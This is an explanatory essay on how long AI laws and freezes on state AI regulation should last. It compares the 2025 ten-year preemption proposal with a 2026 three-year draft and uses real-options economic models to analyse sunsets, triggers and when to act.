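# How Long AI Rules and Regulatory Freezes Should Last, and What Should Reopen Them

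## The decision: how long a rule binds and who can reopen it

Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) regulate the companies that build or use AI systems. More recent proposals would stop governments from making such rules. In either case, a legislature can set how long the law binds or leave its duration open, but it has to choose without knowing what AI systems will be able to do by the time the law ends.

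Two bans proposed in the US Congress about a year apart differed widely in length. In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), part of a budget bill, proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the ban from the bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In June 2026 the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) proposed a narrower ban lasting three years. It is a discussion draft that Trahan, a Democrat, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released for comment.

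Neither text contains a reason for its term, which is ten years in the earlier clause and three in the 2026 draft. The ten-year clause stands next to an appropriation that stays available until September 2035, so its length may reflect the budget calendar more than any view about AI. The 2026 draft introduces its ban with findings about competitiveness and the need for uniform national oversight, which are reasons for having a ban but not for its length. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* does show federal funding for AI oversight running from 2027 to 2029, also three years. Representative Erin Houchin, a supporter, comes closest to giving a rationale in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), where she says the bill "ensures Congress remains engaged as this technology continues to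 evolve". That favours a short term, but it would fit two years or five just as well as three. Defending a particular number would require knowing how much AI will change during the term, how much lawmakers will learn from watching, how hard a mistake would be to undo, and whether anybody will act when the term ends.

### Terms

Some vocabulary first. Most of the examples come from the two proposals.

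- *Preemption*: a higher government's law displaces the laws of governments below it. If Congress bars states from regulating how companies train AI models, a California statute on training loses its force.
- *Regulatory freeze*, or moratorium on rules: a ban on making or enforcing a class of rules for a set time. The ten-year clause of 2025 is one.
- *Obligation*: a duty that a law places on those who build or use AI. The 2026 draft would make the largest developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.
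- *Sunset provision*: a clause that ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The 2026 ban would end three years after enactment "unless Congress acts to reauthorize it".
- *Review clause*: a clause that orders officials to re-examine a law by a date, without ending the law if nothing follows. From January 2028 the 2026 draft would have a federal official advise Congress every year on updating the definition of a "frontier model", meaning one of the most capable models of its time.
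- *Trigger*: an observable event or measurement that by law reopens, activates or ends a rule. Under the 2026 draft, an auditor who finds that a model's new abilities have overturned an earlier safety finding would have seven days to report it.
- *Regulatory sandbox*: a supervised programme in which selected firms test products for a limited time with some rules relaxed or clarified. A regulator might let six lenders try an AI credit-scoring tool on real customers for a year, with one licensing rule waived.

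One provision can fall under several of these headings. For example, the 2026 ban on state laws is legally a preemption, acts as a freeze, and has a sunset.

A freeze restrains lawmakers, while developers carry on under whatever general law remains. People often confuse it with a pause on AI development, which restrains developers and leaves lawmakers free to write more rules. The confusion arises partly because both are called moratoriums. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a restraint on developers: on 12 June 2026 the US government used its export-control powers to forbid the AI company Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. The order did not restrict state legislatures. The freeze of 2025 would have left developers alone and, on Bullock's reading, replaced every state law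 aimed specifically at AI with essentially nothing.

A single bill can restrict both AI developers and state governments. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. Support for or opposition to "the moratorium" in such a bill is unclear unless it specifies whether the moratorium restrains developers or states.

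### Two ways to be wrong

A rule that a legislature adopts too early or keeps too long ends up describing outdated technology, and firms spend money on compliance that protects nobody. A legislature can also act too late, after harm has occurred or the harmful practice has become expensive to change. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts under a mandate from the governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit, calls this an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Early action may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

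Both worries appear in the argument over the 2026 draft. Houchin supports a national standard because fifty different sets of state rules would hold American companies back and do little for consumers. Bullock, who researches severe AI risks, objects that a three-year ban would block the state laws of 2027, 2028 and 2029, and might lock in a framework designed for the AI of 2026. Bullock also cites the June order against Anthropic as an example of acting late, because the government seemed to be caught by surprise, used powers that weren't designed for such models, and gave the company no due process. Bullock argues that regulators need far longer than a few months to build expertise, so a legislature that waits for an emergency will be unprepared for it.

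Supporters of a freeze offer it as protection against premature rules, but a freeze is itself a rule and can also bind for too long. A freeze that lasts too long combines the two errors, because lawmakers remain bound while a harm goes unaddressed. Delay can still be the better choice if useful information is on its way (economists call this the value of waiting), but how much better depends on what information arrives and what is lost by waiting.

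### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

This difficulty predates the AI debate. Collingridge (1980), in *The Social Control of Technology*, called it the "dilemma of control". As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change the technology. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows what to change, and by the time the harms are plain, change has become slow and costly. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but no one could have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the problems were obvious, but so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem,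 the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his description of technology that has become "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that it is extremely difficult to control.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not think would solve this problem. With such decisions, people discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and it does little damage before they fix it. Short terms, sunsets and triggers are all attempts to make a law easy to correct in this way.

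But correctability requires someone to pay for monitoring and for the capacity to change course. Croy objects that how much of this is worth buying depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody can know early on. In 1908, for example, no one could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy concludes that the advice to stay flexible needs at least some ability to predict, and that most technologies allow some. The same applies to choosing how many years an AI law should last. A three-year law is easier to correct than a ten-year law, but firms must plan around an uncertain future and the legislature must find time to revisit the subject. Whether easier correction justifies these burdens depends partly on forecasts of AI.

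Regulation has also worked better than the dilemma implies. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that industrial democracies have brought many technological risks under control since the 1970s, though often late. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before regulators began to clean them up, but regulation then largely caught up. It could do so because the harm came through familiar physics and chemistry, even where the machines were new, and because the damage did not come as a sudden, irreversible collapse. The article finds control harder where a risk depends on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, or where the innovation is a diffuse and weakly defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI seems to fit both descriptions, so the success with car exhaust may not carry over.

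The "pacing problem" is a related complaint about speed. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, describes science and technology as accelerating while legal and ethical oversight has slowed down. The Collingridge dilemma would exist even if law moved quickly, because lawmakers would still know little about a technology in its early stages. The pacing problem, by contrast, depends on how fast the technology changes. Three years bring more change to a fast-moving technology than to a slow one, so a statute governing the fast one becomes outdated sooner.

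Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to the fact that technology changes faster than law. Supporters of a freeze may say that state rules will be obsolete before they take effect, and opponents may answer that a freeze would leave the law even further behind. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, recommends that regulators normally take a middle course, starting with a rule and updating it through periodic review. This approach depends on someone carrying out the reviews and having the power to act on them.

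### Five choices

Every law of this kind, whether it restrains developers or lawmakers, involves five choices. The table shows those choices for the two bans on state laws.

| Choice | Question | Ban proposed in 2025 | Ban drafted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What does it cover? | State and local laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with exceptions | State and local laws specifically regulating the development of AI models |
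| Length | How long does it bind, and from when? | Ten years from enactment | Three years from enactment |
| Trigger | What event would reopen it early? | None | None |
| Who decides | Who can extend, change or end it? | Congress | Congress |
| Default on expiry | What holds if nobody acts? | States may enforce their laws again | States may regulate development again |

Scope and length trade off against each other, so comparing the 2026 ban's three years with the 2025 text's ten is incomplete without comparing what each prohibits. The 2025 text covered any computational process, including ordinary data analytics, whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision. The 2026 ban covers only development, so states can still regulate how people use a finished product. The 2025 text forbade only enforcement, so a state could have passed laws during the ten years and enforced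 them once the ban ended. The 2026 text also forbids states to establish such laws or keep them in effect.

How long a rule binds depends on when its duties begin as well as when they expire. In the 2026 draft, the obligations on developers also expire after three years, but the largest developers would have a year before they had to publish a risk plan or hire an auditor, so those duties might bind for only two years. If Congress had enacted the draft on the last day of 2026, it would have received two of the yearly official reports, due in January 2028 and January 2029, before it had to decide on renewal.

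A trigger ends a term when a specified event occurs. Congress might, for instance, lift a freeze once AI systems pass a particular test of dangerous ability. Someone must then measure that ability and decide whether the trigger has been met. An agency can usually act faster than a legislature, but only within the powers the legislature gave it. Under the 2026 draft, the official who reviews the definitions can recommend new ones but cannot adopt them.

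Congress can repeal its own laws whenever it has the votes, so a ten-year freeze could end in its second year. The term determines which side needs a majority and when, so what happens by default when the term expires can matter more than the number of years.

Suppose a legislature requires developers to report serious AI incidents from 1 January 2027, with a three-year term. In one version, the duty lapses on 1 January 2030 unless the legislature renews it. In the other, officials must review the duty by that date, but it continues unless the legislature repeals it. Say there is a 30 per cent chance that supporters can pass a renewal, a 30 per cent chance that opponents can pass a repeal, and a 40 per cent chance that neither side can pass anything. The duty then has a 30 per cent chance of surviving in the first version and a 70 per cent chance in the second. The term and the political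 odds are the same in both, so the 40-point difference comes from deadlock, which ends the duty in the first version and leaves it in force in the second.

For a freeze the arithmetic is the same, but the winners change places:

| If nobody acts by 1 January 2030 | The rule lapses | The rule continues |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers to report incidents | Developers owe no reports | Developers go on reporting |
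| Ban on state AI laws | States may regulate | States remain barred |

So a person who wants more regulation of AI should prefer the left-hand column for a freeze and the right-hand column for an obligation. The 2026 draft puts both in the left-hand column, with the same wording. If Congress deadlocked, the federal duties on developers would end on the day the states regained their power to regulate, and the draft has no provision on whether older state laws would revive or have to be passed again. The example treats the 40 per cent as fixed, but an approaching deadline could lower it by pushing the two sides into a bargain they would otherwise never have made.

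### What evidence can contribute

Statistical studies of sunset laws provide the most direct evidence on whether deadlines work like that. They cover many laws, nearly all on subjects other than AI. Histories of temporary freezes follow one default at a time over a decade or more. They show the mechanism in detail but can't show what would have happened without the freeze.

Formal models can be used to calculate how long to wait before acting is better than waiting, but they require outside assumptions about what people will learn and what they cannot undo. Capability measurements and forecasts can inform some of these assumptions by estimating how much AI changes in three or ten years, though a large change in capability does not necessarily require a change in the law.

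Studies of sandboxes can help show whether a supervised trial teaches regulators anything they could not have learned otherwise, but the findings are harder to interpret because the participating firms have usually applied to join. Audits of mandated reviews check whether officials did the review and whether anything followed, which *Adaptive Regulation* takes for granted. The test of a trigger is whether a measurement such as training compute, a capability score or a count of incidents would have set it off at the right moment. The record of AI laws and bills from 2024 to 2026 is the most relevant evidence, but it covers the shortest period. It can show how legislators set and moved their dates under pressure, but we will not see what happens when a three-year term that began in 2026 expires until 2029.

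## Formal models: when waiting is worth more than acting

Economists can calculate when it is better to put off a decision. They developed the method for choices such as whether to build on wild land or open a factory, and later applied it to pollution control and lawmaking. An invented example shows how it works for an AI law.

Suppose a legislature is considering an obligation that would cost AI developers a one-time $60 million. If the technology is harmful, the obligation prevents $100 million of harm in each of two periods; otherwise it prevents none. The legislature puts the probability that the technology is harmful at p, and at the end of the first period everyone learns whether it is harmful.

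Acting now yields 200p − 60 on average, which is positive when p is above 0.30, so a conventional cost-benefit test favors acting above that level. But the legislature can also wait, accepting any harm in the first period and imposing the obligation only if the technology has proved harmful. With probability p, it then prevents 100 of harm at a cost of 60, so waiting yields 40p on average. At p = 0.35, acting now yields 10 and waiting yields 14. The two are equal at p = 0.375, so the option to wait raises the threshold for acting from 0.30 to 0.375.

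Comparing the harm delay adds with the money it saves gives the same result. At p = 0.35, delay adds 35 in expected harm during the first period. It also spares firms an unnecessary cost of 60 if the technology proves harmless, an expected saving of 39. Waiting is therefore better than acting by 4. Harm in the second period does not affect the comparison, because the legislature prevents it either way. A technology's long-run danger is therefore no reason to act early, provided the legislature will be able to act later.

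### Quasi-option value and the investment rule

The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and to a similar analysis that the economist Claude Henry published the same year. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) sets out the basic model. A planner can develop a piece of land in the first period, in the second, or never. Development is permanent, and at the start of the second period the planner learns how valuable the land would be developed and undeveloped.

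A planner who ignores the coming information replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average and picks the plan with the highest total. A more careful planner works out the best choice under each possible finding, then averages the results. The second method never gives waiting a lower value, because the average of the best outcomes is at least as large as the best of the average outcomes (E[max] ≥ max E). Arrow and Fisher called the difference between the two values "quasi-option value". It comes from being able to use the information, so it does not depend on the planner disliking risk.

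In the AI example, the obligation takes the place of the development. If a legislature held off in the first period and then learned nothing, at p = 0.35 it would do nothing and get zero, because the obligation would cost 60 and prevent an expected harm of only 35. With the information it gets 14 on average, so the quasi-option value is 14.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* quotes their three conditions: the investor cannot get all the money back, future rewards are uncertain, and the investor can postpone. Fisher illustrates their rule with a firm that could build a factory to make one widget per period forever. The price of widgets will rise or fall after the first period and then stay constant. The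 usual rule is to build if the expected revenue, discounted to the present, exceeds the cost. The Dixit-Pindyck rule also requires the net gain to be at least as large as the value of deciding next period, because building now uses up the chance to decide later. That chance is a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly and hard-to-reverse step once more is known.

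Fisher argues that the two option values are formally equivalent. The algebra supports this when the best plan without new information would also be to hold off at first. In the AI example, however, a legislature that expected to learn nothing would act at once and get 10. The option to postpone is therefore worth only 4, the amount by which waiting beats acting at once, although the information is worth 14 to a legislature that has already held off. That legislature would lose the 14 if it then found that it could not act.

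### Sunk costs and lasting damage

So far only the cost of the law has been irreversible, but harm can be irreversible too. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, working paper 1998, journal article 2000) shows that the two affect the timing of policy in opposite ways. A power company that has installed scrubbers on its chimneys cannot recover the money. Conventional cost-benefit analysis leaves out the value of avoiding that commitment while more is being learned, which biases it toward regulation. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so delay does damage that a later policy cannot undo. Leaving that out biases the analysis against regulation.

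In Pindyck's model, a pollutant accumulates as firms emit it and dissipates at a fixed rate. Everybody knows how much damage a ton does this year, but the figure moves randomly over time, so damage further ahead is harder to predict. At any moment the government can pay a sunk cost to end emissions for good. Its best policy is to do so once yearly damage per ton reaches a critical level, θ*:

θ* = [γ / (γ − 1)] × k(r − α)(r + δ − α) / β

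Here k is the cost of ending one ton of yearly emissions, r is the discount rate, α is the expected growth in damage per ton, δ is the rate at which the pollutant dissipates, and β is the share of emissions that enters the stock. The expression after the multiplication sign is the conventional cost-benefit threshold, and the factor before it corrects for uncertainty. In that factor, γ is always above one and falls towards one as uncertainty grows, which makes the factor larger.

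In Pindyck's numerical example, a $2 billion policy would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. The discount rate is 4 per cent, the pollutant dissipates at 2 per cent a year, and damage per ton has a yearly volatility of 20 per cent. The conventional bar is $16 a ton. With these numbers γ equals 2, so the correction doubles the bar to $32. If damage is currently $20 a ton, acting at once passes the conventional test, with a net gain of $0.5 billion. But the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion, so the government should wait. Raising the volatility to 40 per cent lifts the bar to about $60. A longer-lasting pollutant lowers the bar, from $32 to about $21 if it never dissipates.

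Both forces are easy to add to the AI example. Suppose that unchecked harm in period one leaves damage of 50 that no later law can repair. Acting now would prevent both the harm and this damage. Alternatively, suppose that firms recover half the cost of the obligation if the technology proves harmless and the legislature repeals the law. The value of waiting is 40p in every case, or 14 at p = 0.35.

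| Case | Acting now yields | At p = 0.35 | Act now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost fully sunk, no lasting damage | 200p − 60 | 10 | 0.375 |
| Early harm leaves lasting damage of 50 | 250p − 60 | 27.5 | 0.286 |
| Half the cost comes back on repeal | 170p − 30 | 29.5 | 0.231 |
| Both | 220p − 30 | 47 | 0.167 |

In all four rows, the bar equals the unrecoverable cost divided by the sum of first-period harm, lasting damage and the unrecoverable cost. In the first row, that is 60 / (100 + 0 + 60). If firms could recover everything, the bar would be zero, and any chance of harm would justify acting at once.

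The models can thus quantify Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. In this example, making half the cost recoverable lowers the bar for acting by more than 14 percentage points. How much of the cost is recoverable depends on the obligation. A company can stop filing reports the day a law ends, but it cannot recover the cost of redesigning a product, or the customers it lost by withholding one. So the models can favour early action on a reporting duty and delay on a design standard, even for the same technology and estimate of risk.

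Pindyck's results for gradual policies support the same conclusion. If the government can cut emissions a little at a time, each further cut has its own threshold. In one of his examples, the first tons are cheaper to eliminate than the last, though ending all emissions still costs about $2 billion. Under his formula, with those costs and the discount rate and volatility above, the government should start cutting when damage reaches $24 a ton and eliminate the last tons only when it reaches about $40. A legislature that can choose only between a complete AI code and nothing faces a harder decision than one that can begin with its cheapest measures.

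In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always means more delay, even when damage is permanent. This is because adopting the policy changes the whole future path of emissions, while waiting a month allows only one more month of them. Pindyck concedes that treating every cost as sunk may be extreme. Saphores and Carr, however, also study investment in reducing a pollutant that accumulates, and find that emissions should be cut immediately if uncertainty about the environment is large enough. Pindyck also reports earlier work by Charles Kolstad, in which faster learning is a reason to pollute less at the start if the pollutant never dissipates and policy has no sunk cost. Once policy costs are partly sunk, uncertainty can favor either waiting or acting. The theory therefore does not show that uncertainty about AI is generally a reason for lawmakers to wait, or generally a reason to act now.

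### Laws as investments

*The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) treats a new law as an investment. A legislature spends time and effort on drafting and bargaining that it cannot recover if the law fails. It does not know how useful the law will be, but it can usually postpone the decision. Fagan and Khan, who build on this model, list the conditions that favour delay: the investment in lawmaking cannot be recovered, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of the rule is growing, and its immediate benefits are small.

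AI clearly meets only some of these conditions. A legislature certainly cannot recover the effort it spends on a rule, and AI rules may well become more valuable as people use the technology more. It is much less clear that the environment is becoming more certain. In 2029 lawmakers will know more about the systems of 2026, but by then they will be deciding how to regulate newer ones. If new uncertainties arise as fast as old ones are resolved, a legislature that waits for certainty could wait indefinitely. People who see present harms and people who see speculative ones disagree mainly about whether the immediate benefits are small.

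Legislatures can also choose how precise to make a rule. Obidzinski and Deffains (2006), in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers*, treat imprecision as a kind of flexibility and show that waiting is worth more when a rule is more precise. Regulators and courts can adapt a statute that requires "reasonable" testing to new systems, whereas a statute that prescribes a particular test may become obsolete. A legislature that wants to act early can therefore write a looser rule, but firms will then be less sure what the law requires.

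Another way to act early is to promise to undo the rule if it turns out badly. Lee (2013), in *An Options Approach to Agency Rulemaking*, proposed this to US agencies after a federal appeals court made it harder for them to defend rules without firm data. Under his scheme, an agency would adopt a contested rule with an enforceable commitment to repeal it, or exempt some firms, if specified conditions arose. The commitment raises the rule's expected net benefit, so Lee argues that courts should demand less evidence at the start. In the AI example, the option to repeal the rule and recover half the cost raises the value of acting at p = 0.35 from 10 to 29.5.

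Listokin (2008), in *Learning Through Policy Variation*, argues that uncertainty about a policy's results is an advantage if the legislature can reverse it. The legislature can keep a policy that does very well and end one that does badly, so it gains more from the good outcomes than it loses from the bad ones. Lee likewise finds options most valuable when a rule's net benefit varies widely. Uncertainty therefore favours trying a rule when repeal is easy, whereas in Pindyck's model of sunk costs it favours waiting.

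Spitzer and Talley (2014), in *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*, model a regulator, subject to judicial review, that can either study a rule in advance or adopt it provisionally and observe the results. They find no principled reason to exclude the value of such experiments from cost-benefit analysis. They also find that regulators are plausibly too eager to experiment and judges too resistant. An agency's claim that its rule is a useful experiment therefore deserves some scepticism, but not automatic rejection.

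All these arguments for acting early depend on officials repealing rules when they should. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre at Utah State University, cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that 67.4 per cent of US regulations have never been updated. Some of those rules may have needed no change, but the figure suggests that officials do not routinely reconsider what they have adopted. *Regulatory Fog* (Warren and Wilkening, 2010) offers one explanation, using a model in which a rule makes it harder for the regulator to see whether the rule is still needed. If no accidents happen under an AI safety obligation, for example, the obligation may be working or the technology may have been harmless all along. Regulation can therefore persist even when it is probably inefficient.

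In the worked example, if the legislature has only a 30 per cent chance of repealing a useless obligation, the value of acting now at p = 0.35 falls from 29.5 to about 16, barely above the 14 from waiting.

### What a freeze does to the option

Opponents of early AI regulation have explicitly used the idea of real options. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold an option on AI because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. He adds that they already have other tools, including consumer protection powers and product recalls. In *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation*, Stout (2025), of the International Center for Law & Economics, applies the idea to the ten-year moratorium on state enforcement that the House committee proposed in May 2025. Stout writes that the moratorium would preserve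 the "option value" of developing better information before regulating comprehensively.

A legislature that chooses to wait can still act when the information arrives, which is the source of the 14 in the example. A freeze removes that option for as long as it lasts, at least for the lawmakers it binds. If the freeze covers both periods, the legislature learns the truth after the first but cannot act on it, so the 14 falls to zero.

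Stout can reply that the freeze binds only the states. Congress could still legislate, and Stout says that federal agencies should spend the period studying AI and building expertise. The option to act later would then belong to Congress, and it would be worth 14 multiplied by a, the probability that Congress acts if the technology proves harmful. If a is 0.9, the option is worth 12.6, but if a is 0.3, it is worth only 4.2. Whether a moratorium preserves option value therefore depends mostly on how readily Congress would respond.

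The effect of a freeze depends on its length as well as on who holds the power. A freeze that covers only the first period does no harm at p = 0.35, since a sensible legislature would have waited anyway and can act as soon as the truth is known. The models therefore support a freeze that ends no later than the information arrives. They do not establish whether that means two years or ten, which depends on how fast AI changes and how quickly evidence accumulates. Even a short freeze does harm if the risk is high enough. At p = 0.5, acting now yields 40 and waiting yields 20, so a one-period freeze halves the benefit.

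A freeze can help if states would otherwise act too soon. At p = 0.35, a state that legislates immediately gets 10. A one-period freeze would raise that to 14, but a two-period freeze with no federal action would reduce it to zero. At p = 0.10, legislating immediately loses 40, so even the two-period freeze is better. The option-based case for a freeze therefore assumes that state lawmakers will misuse their option. If they would use it well, a freeze can only reduce value, apart from any benefit from preventing conflicting laws.

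Those savings are the other half of Stout's case. A national company may have to meet the strictest requirement of every state, and much of the compliance cost is fixed, so it burdens small firms most. Stout cites a projection that the lack of uniform US privacy law costs an extra $98–112 billion a year, of which small businesses bear $20–23 billion. In the example, let S be the saving from avoiding conflicting AI rules. At p = 0.35, if S exceeds 14(1 − a), a freeze over both periods is better than leaving the states free to wait and then act. That threshold is 9.8 when a is 0.3 and falls to 2.8 when a is 0.8.

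The privacy projection cannot settle the value of S, because it concerns a different body of law and a freeze on AI rules saves money only to the extent that states would have passed conflicting ones. S and a may also be connected. Rinehart suggests that large technology companies ask for federal legislation partly because one federal law is easier to comply with than many state laws. If so, a freeze that removes the state laws would give companies less reason to press Congress, which may lower a. The breadth of the freeze also matters. The 2026 draft would still let states regulate how people use AI, which would preserve part of the option even if Congress did nothing.

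Stout's separate and possibly stronger argument is that the law on fraud, discrimination and product liability already deals with many of the harms that people attribute to AI. Suppose existing law prevents half the harm in the example, leaving 50 per period for the new obligation to prevent. After one period of waiting, the obligation would cost 60 to prevent 50, so the legislature would not adopt it even if the technology were harmful. The option is then worth nothing, and a freeze gives up nothing unless p is above 0.60, where acting at once would be worth the cost. That would be a good reason not to fear a freeze, but it depends on how well current law works, and it would also mean that the moratorium has no option value to preserve.

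Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, draw the opposite lesson from the same theory. They agree with supporters of a freeze that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now, but they want governments to prepare in the meantime. Building the capacity to regulate takes years, they argue, and AI might transform the economy within ten, so a government that merely waits may have no usable option when it needs one. They want governments to require companies to share safety information, protect whistleblowers and fund testing. One reporting rule they cite, which the Biden administration proposed, would have required about five companies each to email the government every few months. Bullock (2026), in a shorter statement of the case, lists "avoiding premature and overbroad preemption of state laws" among the ways to keep options open.

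Gibson and Tang, at the Harvard Kennedy School, also describe AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it, but they conclude that policymakers should lean towards caution because the potential harm is so severe. Rinehart uses the theory to argue against passing AI bills. In terms of the example, they disagree about the inputs: how likely and lasting the harm is, how much of a law's cost is sunk, and who will be able to act later.

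### Known odds, one decider and free information

The calculations treat p as known. No one can estimate the probability that a future AI system will be harmful closely enough to tell 0.35 from 0.40, yet in the base case that difference reverses the decision. A more modest approach is to calculate the bar first and then check whether all reasonable estimates of p fall on the same side of it. This is close to the break-even analysis that Gibson and Tang discuss for AI rules. An obligation with a bar of 0.02 may be easy to justify without agreement on p, but one with a bar of 0.35 probably is not.

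Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort (2013) tested a model of waiting in a laboratory, where participants watched an uncertain situation and chose when to take an irreversible step. They waited longer when the risk was greater, as the model predicts. They also waited longer when the odds were unclear, although the model predicts that people who dislike unclear odds will wait less. A legislature's reluctance to act on a poorly understood technology may therefore reflect a common human tendency, and is weak evidence that waiting is better.

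The basic models also have a single decider who bears all the costs, receives all the benefits and can act at will, whereas real legislatures deadlock. Suppose a legislature that waits has only a probability b of passing the obligation once the harm is plain. Waiting is then worth 14b and acting now is worth 10, so waiting is better only if b is above about 0.71. A divided legislature might face even odds, in which case waiting is worth 7 and the legislature should act while it has the votes. Visible harm might make agreement easier, which would raise b. Parisi and colleagues extend their model to allow for political time preference, meaning that lawmakers may weigh early and late results differently than the public would. For example, an official facing an election next year may care little about an option whose benefits arrive in three years.

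Finally, the information in the example arrives by itself and costs nothing. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher likewise assumed that the planner learns the consequences of development whether or not anybody develops the land. If the legislature had to pay for research to learn the truth, waiting at p = 0.35 would be better only if the research cost less than 4. The legislature may also fail to learn the truth in time. With an 80 per cent chance of learning it and an 80 per cent chance of then passing the law, waiting is worth about 9, and acting now is better.

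The main argument for reporting duties during a period of waiting is that they can raise the chance that lawmakers learn what they are waiting to learn, even though they prevent little harm directly. A freeze that also blocks these duties makes that information less likely to arrive, unless it comes from another source, such as use of the technology. In another extension of their model, Parisi and colleagues include one such source: putting a law into effect provides information. In some models of AI regulation, learning depends on how widely firms deploy the technology.

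## Models of AI regulation: what learning depends on

Waiting helps only if lawmakers learn something in the meantime, and economists who model AI regulation disagree about how that happens. Evidence of harm may emerge over time regardless of what anyone does, or it may emerge only when people use the technology or when a developer runs a test. This affects how long a rule should last, because a strict rule that prevents evidence from emerging can expire without lawmakers having learned anything.

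In the four models below, a government restricts developers or users. None includes a freeze on lawmakers, though in some the effect of such a freeze is easy to work out.

### Time as evidence

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster at an unknown date. After a disaster, any sector that still uses the new technology does damage, and some sectors cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's quality, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

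In one model, people can learn about a technology without using it. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, so as long as nothing happens, the probability μ that one is coming falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). A sector should switch to the technology once the extra output exceeds μ × λ × η times the discounted loss from being stuck with it, where η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The sectors where the technology would do the least damage therefore adopt it first. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up as μ falls.

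In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent. A disaster, if one is coming, is 20 years away on average. Each sector has a 50 per cent chance of being unable to switch back, and damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If it grows 1.8 points faster, the best path takes almost 60. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because faster growth raises the damage a disaster would do, and because it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison.

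With these numbers, three years without a disaster lower μ only from 20 per cent to 17.7 per cent, and ten years lower it to 13.2 per cent. If the average wait for a disaster were two years instead of 20, three years without one would lower μ to about 5 per cent. Lawmakers would therefore learn very little from a three-year restriction in the first case and a great deal in the second.

Firms in the model bear only part of the damage, so they adopt too early and sometimes in the wrong order. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but the government would need very detailed information to set it. A simpler policy lets the less dangerous sectors choose when to adopt the technology and bars the others from using it until a fixed date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some such policy is better than no regulation. They call it a regulatory sandbox, although it involves no supervised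 trial. A fixed date can replace a trigger here because anyone can calculate today what μ will be in ten years if nothing has gone wrong.

The ideal tax eventually fades to nothing only if λ, the rate at which people learn about the new technology's dangers, is higher than the technology's growth rate. In the example, λ is 5 per cent a year and the technology grows by at most 3.8 per cent, so the tax does fade. If capability grew faster than learning, the case for regulating would get stronger over time, and a sunset would remove the rule while it was becoming more valuable.

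All this assumes that people learn about the technology as time passes, even if nobody uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption mostly for simplicity, and they concede that early adoption may in practice increase the risk or help people learn. They add that faster adoption can be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

### Harm that shows only in use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replies directly to that model. He calls its assumption "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harm comes to light only if people use AI, and sooner the more they use it.

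Suppose full use of AI yields a benefit of 40 in each of two periods and, if AI is harmful, also does damage of 100 in each. A government that could learn nothing would allow it only if the probability of harm were below 40 per cent. At 50 per cent, full use loses 10 on average in the first period, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. The government then keeps AI only if it is harmless, which gives it a 50 per cent chance of gaining 40 in the second period, or 36 after discounting by a tenth. The expected total is −10 + 18 = 8, so it is worth allowing AI to find out. The highest probability of harm at which the government should allow AI rises from 40 per cent to about 56 per cent.

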